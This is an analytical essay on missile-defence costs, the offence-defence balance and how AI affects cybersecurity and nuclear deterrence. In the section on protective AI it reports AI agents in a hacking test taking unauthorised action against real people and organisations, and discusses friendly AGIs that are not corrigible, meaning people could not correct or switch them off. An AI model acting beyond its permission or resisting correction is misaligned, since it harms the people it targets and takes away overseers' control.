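Attackers have already made their missiles burn faster. North Korea, for example, switched from the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, to the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. By the American Physical Society's figures, engaging ten Hwasong-15s would take about 4,000 interceptors, and engaging ten Hwasong-18s would take about four times as many. North Korea probably made the switch because solid-fuel missiles are easier to hide and quicker to launch, not to defeat interceptor satellites, which don't exist yet.

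Shortening a missile's burn time further may not be very hard. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if its builders accepted 5 percent more weight. According to Stein and colleagues, an advisory panel on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative heard that 60 seconds was possible if the missile carried up to 20 percent less payload. Russia reportedly designed its Topol-M to burn faster than its predecessor, partly to complicate missile defence.

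Replacing an arsenal costs money and can take a decade or more, so a shield might work well for a few years against missiles an enemy had already built. But the United States would also need about a decade to put a large fleet in orbit, which would give the enemy time to prepare.

An attacker with slow missiles could also launch cheap unarmed rockets that look like armed missiles from above, so that the defence wastes interceptors on them. A system with a very short release time would have little chance to identify the decoys. Another option is to give each warhead its own small engine, so that the warheads separate as soon as the main engines stop. Russia tested a similar arrangement in 2017.

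An attacker could also shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptor satellites at about one-fortieth of the satellites' cost. Stein and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have tested are much more expensive than the ones in that study. Still, a fleet that cheap to shoot down would fail Nitze's survival test, and protecting it would add to its cost.

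Even if an interceptor destroys a missile, the warhead may survive and land short of its target. A working warhead from a North Korean missile aimed at Chicago, for example, could fall on Canada.

### The price of stopping ten missiles

In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion, with interceptors in orbit accounting for about 60 percent of that.

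CBO assumed a fleet of 7,800 satellites that could fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is 390 satellites for every interceptor within reach, close to the ratios above. Stein and colleagues think CBO must have assumed a release time of around 15 seconds to get a number that low, although CBO doesn't give one. If they are right, even this trillion-dollar system would leave no time for a human decision.

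The satellites would cost $22 million each on average. They have to fly low enough that the thin air gradually drags them down, so each lasts about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites.

Rockets have become much cheaper, as supporters of Golden Dome often point out, but even making launches free would hardly change the cost of the space layer, because launches now make up less than 5 percent of it. When CBO looked at space-based interceptors in 2025, it relied on older studies that assumed launch prices of about $10,000 a pound (about $22,000 a kilogram), according to Defense News (2025). The 2026 estimate assumes $500 a kilogram, which is lower than typical prices today.

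An enemy could exceed this fleet's capacity by launching an eleventh missile. To engage it, the United States would need 780 more satellites, or about 3,000 over 20 years, at a cost of $66 billion. The American Physical Society estimates that an additional missile costs about $20 million, based on the American Minuteman III. That probably understates the real cost, since a country also has to pay for the warhead, the silo and the crew. Even at $200 million per missile, the defender would spend 330 times as much as the attacker.

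Some of that gap might close as satellites get cheaper. The American Physical Society estimated a ratio of about 1,000 to one for liquid-fuel missiles, and thought commercial methods might cut the cost by a factor of ten or more. But for the defender's spending to match the attacker's on a $200 million missile, each satellite would have to cost about $67,000. At CBO's launch price, putting a 715-kilogram satellite in orbit would cost about $360,000, excluding construction.

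The comparison is least lopsided for Russia's Sarmat, a huge liquid-fuel missile that may carry ten warheads. By Stein and colleagues' figures, a fleet with a 30-second release could engage 34 Sarmats for about $11 billion initially and $2.3 billion a year afterwards. Over 20 years, that is around $1.7 billion per missile, or $170 million per warhead. But this assumes an interceptor costs only $1.3 million, which they consider unlikely. It also counts shots that arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missile may have released most of its warheads.

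The defender has one advantage because the satellites circle the whole band, so the same fleet that guards against ten missiles from North Korea can also guard against ten from Iran. The size of the fleet depends on the largest number of missiles an enemy can launch from one area within about three minutes, after which other satellites move in to fill the gap. Missiles scattered across a large country are therefore cheaper to defend against than the same number in one field. But a country with hundreds of missiles can easily launch more than ten from one area, and CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have.

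### Golden Dome's managers disagree

General Guetlein thinks CBO priced the wrong system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*, he said that CBO had taken technology from the early 2000s, meant for defending small areas, and multiplied it to cover the country. He also complained that CBO hadn't consulted his office before publishing. His office briefed CBO four months later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026).

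CBO says it priced a hypothetical system because the Pentagon hasn't released the real design. It suggested that the official estimate of $185 billion might be lower than its own because the real system is smaller, or because some of the money will come from elsewhere in the defence budget. Defense One (2026) reports that removing the space-based interceptors would cut CBO's total to $448 billion, which is still more than twice the official figure, though CBO's estimate covers a longer period.

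Guetlein says his system will cost far less than CBO's, and he could be right if he chooses a smaller fleet or much cheaper satellites. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed 2,000 satellites for about $25 billion, roughly $12 million each, and Guetlein hopes that AI and new manufacturing methods will lower prices further. But Booz Allen's satellites would weigh only 40 to 80 kilograms each. The physicist David Wright calculated that the part that hits the missile would weigh 95 kilograms with its fuel, without the rocket that carries it there.

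If Guetlein's secret design relies on hitting missiles during the boost phase, most of its interceptors will be out of range when the enemy launches, whatever they cost. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* notes that Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, studied several possible designs and found that they needed about as many interceptors as CBO had estimated. Guetlein's best reply may be that he has other options if these interceptors cost too much.

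### Warheads and balloons

If Guetlein gives up on boost-phase interceptors, the defence will have to make most of its interceptions in midcourse. It will have 20 minutes or more to do so and won't need thousands of satellites. But it will have to tell the warheads from decoys, which can be as simple as foil balloons. A 2012 National Academies study called this the most formidable challenge for midcourse defence.

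The United States plans to fire four or five of its 44 interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four shots per object, one missile that released a warhead and ten convincing balloons could use up all 44. The interceptors cost about $70 million each, so responding to that one missile would cost about $3.1 billion.

AI might make it much easier to tell warheads from decoy balloons. Modern systems are very good at combining weak clues, such as how an object wobbles or how quickly it cools, which may differ between a warhead and a balloon. Suppose 1,500 warheads arrive with ten balloons each, and the defence fires two interceptors at every object. It needs 33,000 interceptors, and if each is 80 percent reliable, 60 warheads get through. Now suppose an AI system recognises 95 percent of the warheads and mistakes only 10 percent of the balloons for warheads. If the defence fires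 only at the objects the system identifies as warheads, it needs 5,850 interceptors.

But the AI also mistakes 75 real warheads for balloons, so the defence doesn't shoot at them. Together with the 57 that survive two shots, 132 warheads arrive, more than twice as many as before. Operators could set the system to dismiss fewer objects, but it would then shoot at more balloons. The numbers are invented, but any classifier that makes mistakes has this trade-off, and extra interceptors cannot stop a warhead that the system has classified as a balloon.

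How good the AI could become depends mostly on the sensors, because it can't use differences between objects that no sensor has recorded. An interceptor's infrared sensor first sees the objects about a minute before impact, and only as points of light until the last few seconds. Ground radars can watch them for longer, but one large nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would struggle to track anything behind it.

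The AI would also need training data, but the defender is unlikely to have detailed information about an enemy's decoys, some of which the enemy can test secretly on the ground. A system trained on American guesses about Chinese balloons might fail to recognise the real ones. The attacker could also vary the shape, coating and temperature of each balloon, so that there is no typical decoy to learn, and could use AI to design them.

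The problem may still be solvable. Decoys can fail too, especially if the attacker has never flown them, and North Korea has much less experience with them than Russia has. The defender could also gather new information, for example by using lasers to observe the objects more closely, instead of analysing the old information more cleverly. The Pentagon had a programme to put such lasers on drones, but it requested no funding for it in its 2022 budget. American tests have not settled the question. When they included decoys, the planners made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance with that difference.

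The atmosphere eventually strips away light decoys, but only about ten seconds before the explosion.

### Interceptors in the wars with Iran

Interceptors have been used far more against shorter-range missiles. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Around half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. Israel did better in June 2025, when it stopped 86 percent. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes interception rates in the 2026 war as high but not perfect. Some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they didn't stop American and allied operations.

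This is a large improvement on 1991, when American Patriot batteries hit few, if any, of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired during the Gulf War. Hitting a missile with another missile can now work in a real war.

The wars also used up interceptors quickly. The United States fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of its supply, in 12 days in June 2025, according to JINSA's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors*. By July 2026, CSIS estimated that the war with Iran had used about 65 percent of the Patriot interceptors and reduced the THAAD stock by 38 percent. Army Times (2026) reports that this left fewer than 1,000 Patriots and 234 to 278 THAADs. These outside estimates vary. The July figures imply that the United States had used around 140 to 170 THAADs, while an earlier estimate in Fox News was 190 to 290.

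The immediate problem was production more than money. The United States can afford to replace the interceptors, but its factories build them slowly, and Iran could keep firing in the meantime. A nuclear attack would be over too soon for production to matter, so the defender would need enough interceptors before it began and would have to keep them ready for decades, even if it never fired one.

Iran also attacked the equipment the interceptors depend on. According to The Jerusalem Post, a report by JINSA, a Washington think tank, found that Iran had struck major radars, satellite dishes and communications links. Losing a radar is an example of a shared cause of failure, because it can make every interceptor that relied on that radar less useful at once.

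The high interception rates are weak evidence that a defence would work against intercontinental missiles. The Iranian missiles flew about 1,000 kilometres at around 3 kilometres a second, while an intercontinental warhead travels ten times as far and more than twice as fast. Many of the interceptors worked inside the atmosphere, where decoy balloons don't help the attacker. Iran also gave advance warning of its April 2024 attack, so its opponents had time to prepare.

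The biggest difference is that a nuclear warhead that gets through does far more damage than a conventional one. In April 2024 about ten Iranian warheads struck their targets, which included two air bases, and did very little damage. Ten nuclear warheads on Israeli cities would probably have destroyed the country. If a defence stopped 86 percent of 1,500 nuclear warheads, 210 would still arrive.

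## Is destruction always easier than defence?

Stopping a nuclear missile costs far more than launching one, and many people see this as an example of a general rule that destruction is easier than defence. If the rule always holds, there is little reason to hope that AI will make defence work, against missiles or anything else.

The rule combines three claims: destroying something takes less effort than building it, attacking costs less than defending, and one failure of the defence is enough for disaster. One claim can be true when another is false, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

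Destroying something is nearly always easier than building it, because bricks can be arranged as rubble in countless ways and as a house in very few. But an attacker may also have to get past a defence, which can be the hard part. For example, a laptop can encrypt a file in under a second with a key so long that no existing computer could find it by guessing. Reading the file is then much harder for a spy than encrypting it was for its owner, though a spy who can reach the laptop can still destroy the file by smashing the machine.

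An attack can also be easy without being disastrous. Shoplifting costs a thief less than guards and cameras cost the shop, but a shop can lose a few shirts every week and stay open. By contrast, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks of the smallpox virus. Guarding the laboratories is much easier than raiding them, but a single theft could kill millions of people.

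Nuclear weapons are so hard to defend against because a warhead destroys in seconds a city that took centuries to build, an extra missile is much cheaper than the means of stopping it, and one warhead can kill a million people.

### The attacker's advantages

People who think destruction is always easier than defence usually argue that the defender has to cover everything, while the attacker needs only one gap. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. If a building has 100 entrances and each lock works 99 percent of the time, a burglar who tries them all has a 63 percent chance of getting in.

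The attacker also chooses when to strike, so the defender has to be ready every day. And the defender has to prepare for methods nobody has used yet, while the attacker needs only one.

Defenders have advantages too. Soldiers who stay behind cover are harder to hit than soldiers who advance, and an old rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender at the point where it tries to break through. Many attacks also require a long series of steps, and the defender needs to stop only one of them. If an attack takes 32 steps and the defender has a 5 percent chance of catching each one, the attack succeeds only about 19 percent of the time.

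### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks that luck, more than caution, explains why nobody has drawn a black one.

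Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world.

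Very few people want to destroy a city, but even a few could do enormous damage. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it regardless of the punishment, which is at least 8,000 in a world of eight billion. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities.

Bostrom also compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were one bulky nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably not last more than a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release. Since both weapons take the same effort to make, the different outcomes are due entirely to how much harm one successful attack does.

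The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

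Bostrom proposes drastic protections, including much stronger global governance and policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI monitors the recordings. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom admits it could also help a tyrant stay in power forever. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

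Bostrom's argument requires only one black ball, so it could be right even if defence is easier than attack in nearly every other case. He accepts that inventing an affordable protection can end a vulnerability, but thinks such a protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

### When both sides spend more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that whether attack or defence has the advantage often also depends on how much the two sides spend. In their models, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

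One model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes *D* of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

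| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days the attacker ends up with, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly all the flaws it finds. As both sides find more, the defender will already have fixed a larger share of the flaws the attacker finds. A tool that made both sides better at finding flaws would therefore help attackers if it raised each side's total from two to five, but help defenders if it raised each total from five to eight.

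Who gets the tool first matters a great deal. If both sides start out finding two flaws and only the defender moves up to eight, the attacker's expected number of zero-days falls from 1.6 to 0.4. If only the attacker moves up to eight, it rises to 6.4.

In the model, a defence can also improve greatly and still fail. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 percent of them, the attacker still has about ten zero-days. If one zero-day is enough to cause disaster, the defender has to find almost every flaw.

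The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. It assumes that programmers add no new flaws, which is optimistic, that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it, and that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if both sides used similar automated tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

Their model of a ground invasion behaves in much the same way. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division from each side, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. If each country has two divisions, the defender must spread them thinly along the border, while the attacker can concentrate on two points and get more than half of its force across. With five divisions each, the defender can put half a division at every point, and none of the attacking force gets across.

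Germany's invasion of France in 1940 may be a real example. France had fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but had not extended it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. They also think more troops on both sides in 1944 could have allowed Germany to defend every beach where it thought the Allies might land.

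This shift towards defence happens only if the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets this condition. In their example, a ship defends itself with interceptors, which would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall. If each interceptor works 80 percent of the time and the ship fires two at each missile, an attack with ten missiles produces 0.4 hits on average. An attack with 1,000 missiles, met by 2,000 interceptors, produces 40. The share of missiles that gets through is 4 percent in both cases, but a handful of hits can destroy a ship or a city.

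Drones might be different because a defending drone can hover, coordinate with others and attack several enemies in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

### Can a technology be defensive?

Some scholars of international relations object that nobody can sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. An army can use tanks to invade or to drive back an invasion. A fortress can protect a border and also free soldiers to attack elsewhere. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but a country that strikes first could use it to stop the retaliation.

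In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answered critics who said that the balance between offence and defence had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They proposed comparing the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces, which avoids labelling individual weapons as offensive or defensive. David Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still questions whether any such balance is meaningful enough to affect how likely or severe wars are.

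The critics are right about the labels, but it can still make sense to ask how much a particular attacker would have to spend to achieve a particular goal against a particular defender. So Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to talk about "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance. For example, a spy who wants to read an encrypted file faces a different balance from one who wants to smash the laptop. On this view, a rule that covers every kind of destruction and defence is much too broad to be useful.

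### Software in 2026

Software is a good test of the rule that destruction is easier than defence, because AI has recently become very good at finding software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

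In December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through its hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost as $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had first seen a model finish an easier, weakly defended network only that April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

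A real attack would have been harder. No security staff were watching the network, and the testers had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But the network was probably more secure than those of many real companies. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

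Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

AISI spent five months on the network that was attacked for $168, but most of that time went into building a whole company network. The contrast therefore mainly shows that building is harder than breaking, not that attack is vastly cheaper than defence. It would be fairer to compare the cost of finding a flaw for an attacker with the cost for the owner, who can use the same AI.

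The owner's costs have fallen too. When AISI tested its own research platform, a model found, for under £150, a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The attack chained five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* puts the cost at $152 per fix. In two British government pilots, AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

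Software fixes also have a great advantage over interceptors because they can be copied and reused. Once a programmer has written a fix, every computer that runs the software can install it at almost no cost, and it keeps working against every attacker who tries to exploit that flaw. An interceptor works at most once, and no comparable fix can make a city withstand a nuclear explosion.

In October 2026, for example, AI helped researchers find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of the world's websites. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*, two critical flaws could in theory have let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. A single set of fixes protected every site that installed it.

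But publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new. Website owners then have to install the fix before attackers work out how to use the flaw. In late October, governments and companies were working on urgent updates to close the two PHP flaws.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a longer head start through Project Glasswing. It let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to secure their software and did not release the model to the public. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* lists Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the US government among the partners. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this is the case where only the defender gets the better tool.

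The head start may be short, though. Australia's signals intelligence agency warned that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, AISI reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

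Many defenders are also slow to use what they have. The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, but a company that installs every update immediately may break something it depends on, a risk attackers don't face. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders can't give AI agents as much freedom as attackers can. He suggests automating the least risky jobs first, which are often those where the AI only advises a person.

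Fixing flaws one at a time may not be enough. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's view that this approach can't keep up with machines that find flaws so quickly, and that the long-term answer is technology that rules out whole classes of flaw. For example, some programming languages prevent most of the memory errors that attackers have exploited for decades. Such technology would reduce *N* in the model, which helps the defender however hard the attacker searches.

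So far, AI has mostly made old attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC found that 88 percent of the incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Much of the attackers' current advantage therefore comes from neglect. A well-run company might soon be able to find nearly all its important flaws before anyone else does, but a hospital with twenty-year-old machines that nobody can update will be in more danger every year.

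Biology looks worse for defenders, because an infection spreads from person to person on its own, while someone has to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and then give it to billions of people. Some protections, such as cleaner indoor air and better monitoring of outbreaks, don't require anyone to know the germ in advance, and they could be very valuable if governments paid for them before a pandemic. It is less clear how long governments and companies can keep dangerous biological AI tools from people who would misuse them. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing risky material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the protection.

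### Could protective AI guard the world?

Some people hope that well-behaved AI systems will protect the world from hostile ones, much as the owners of a network can defend it with the same models its attackers use. If this worked, countries would have less need to agree on a pause in AI development, which would be very hard to negotiate.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) doubts that good AGIs would protect the world from bad ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Byrnes expects good AGIs to fail in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defence in some areas, and partly because people would not trust them enough to let them do what was necessary. Good AGIs might also have too few resources, and might have to prevent a bad AGI from being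 built instead of fighting it afterwards.

The problem of trust has become easier to see since Byrnes wrote. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine test of hacking skills, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. A government that knows this will hesitate to let such agents control its defences. But if it makes them wait for approval at every step, a hostile AI without that restriction may act faster.

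The remedies Byrnes thinks might work are all extreme. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or the world could build an enormous system of defences. The remaining option is to rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning people could not correct or switch them off. This would solve the problem of slow approvals, but a mistake in the AGI's goals could be permanent.

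Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he argued that people should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised. Buterin thinks mountains helped Switzerland stay free by making it hard to conquer, and he wants technology to give everyone similar protection. Unlike Bostrom's surveillance tags, most of these defences would not require people to trust a central authority.

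Bostrom supports a related idea he calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. But he warns that this can't solve the problem where destruction keeps its advantage even after both technologies have matured. That may be true of nuclear weapons, though probably not of software.

Improving defence only partway can also be risky. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two countries choose how many weapons to build and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few weapons to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short. The worst case is in between, where each country needs a lot of weapons to deter the other and any war is large. The model is about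 rival states, so it is not a reason to hold back a vaccine or a software fix, but it does suggest that a small improvement in a missile shield may not make countries safer.

Buterin doesn't assume that defences will be ready in time either. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.

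## Could a lead in AI disarm a nuclear rival?

A missile defence that has to stop a whole arsenal is extremely expensive, but a country that strikes first only has to intercept the missiles it fails to destroy. If AI helped it find and destroy nearly all of its rival's missiles, even a modest defence might be enough to stop the rest.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects AI to take over most of the engineering and office work that makes satellites and missiles expensive. By the mid-2030s, the country with the best AI could therefore buy military hardware for about a tenth of today's prices, while its rivals still paid full price.

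### Everything at once

An attacker would have to do several things at nearly the same time. It would have to prevent its rival from launching on warning, find and destroy every missile submarine and mobile launcher, destroy the silos before their missiles launched, and then intercept whatever survived. Pimpale adds that the attacker's leaders would have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that none of this is physically impossible, and that deterrence has lasted because doing it all on the necessary scale costs too much.

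An attacker could be very likely to destroy each of a rival's submarines and still fail to destroy them all. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke on a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2026.

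An attacker could also try to cut the rival's leaders off from their forces. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help by hacking, which might disrupt the rival's warnings or launch orders. But American nuclear command has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a war. Even if the hack worked, Russia's Perimeter system or a British submarine commander could still retaliate.

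No one could rehearse the whole attack either. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the same podcast, imagined someone telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to risk the country on that claim.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a first strike has to be. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's arsenal would be pointless, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think rivals would take American threats more seriously if the United States could limit its losses. If they are right, AI could matter a great deal even if it never makes a perfect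 strike possible.

The taboo may be harder to overcome than Pimpale suggests. Pimpale thinks very accurate missiles would let an attacker use small warheads with little fallout and kill tens of thousands instead of millions, a death toll within the range of wars that countries are willing to start. But a leader would have to trust both that estimate and the plan. Winter-Levy notes that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when only the Americans had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it.

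### Hiders and seekers

Countries protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making both hardening and hiding less effective.

The clearest evidence in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* is that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo required 49 of these warheads in 1985 and two in 2017.

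Satellites can easily find silos, so a country that fears a first strike has to rely mostly on weapons that move. Lieber and Press think these are becoming easier to find too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster.

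AI could help a lot in finding mobile launchers, because the search requires picking out a pattern in more data than human analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz points out that the attacker has to track all the launchers at once, pass their locations to its weapons, and hit them before they move. If a launcher can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres by then. Doubling its speed would quadruple the area. The defender can also hang netting over roads or build fake launchers, neither of which requires good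 AI.

Submarines are harder to find. Pimpale suggests searching for them with radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and with lasers that can reach depths of 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Winter-Levy replies that radar barely penetrates seawater, that the area to search covers tens of millions of square miles, and that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Horowitz doubts that small drones would have enough power to follow a submarine for long or could report its position quickly from underwater.

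Lieber and Press have a precedent, since the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. But American submarines are quieter than those Soviet submarines were, and they can reach the open ocean without passing through narrow gaps. Snyder and Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think the American submarine force was becoming vulnerable.

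Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that better computers will make hidden forces easy to find. In the 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) recalls that the head of the US Air Force predicted in 1996 that, within the first quarter of the new century, the military would be able to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and mobile launchers are still hard to find.

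Part of Geist's explanation is that more data doesn't help if the enemy has faked some of it. An analyst needs a theory about which data to ignore, and can't get one from the data. Geist also argues from computer science that combining evidence from many sensors can, in the worst cases, require more calculation than any computer could finish in time to be useful.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who admires the book, notes that real battles may not be the worst cases, and that an approximate answer is often much quicker to compute. This is a good reply for hunting tanks, where the military can miss a few, but it is less convincing for a first strike, where missing one submarine could leave the rival with 200 warheads.

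Geist's argument about deception is stronger. A country knows its own launchers better than its enemy does, so it can use AI to simulate the enemy's search for them and test which tricks defeat it. Geist calls such systems "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025) writes that the machines in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* combine AI-generated deepfakes with false signals and radar deception. But a country that is far behind in AI may not know which tricks its rival's system can detect, so its simulation could give it false confidence.

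The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lieber and Press still think powerful countries can protect their arsenals, but they expect weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle. Russia and the United States have many ways to keep a few hundred warheads safe. North Korea has far fewer options, and an attacker with better AI might find most of its launchers.

### A hundredfold discount

Pimpale's forecast depends on reversing the cost-exchange ratio. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile stopped by a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend ten cents for each dollar the attacker spent.

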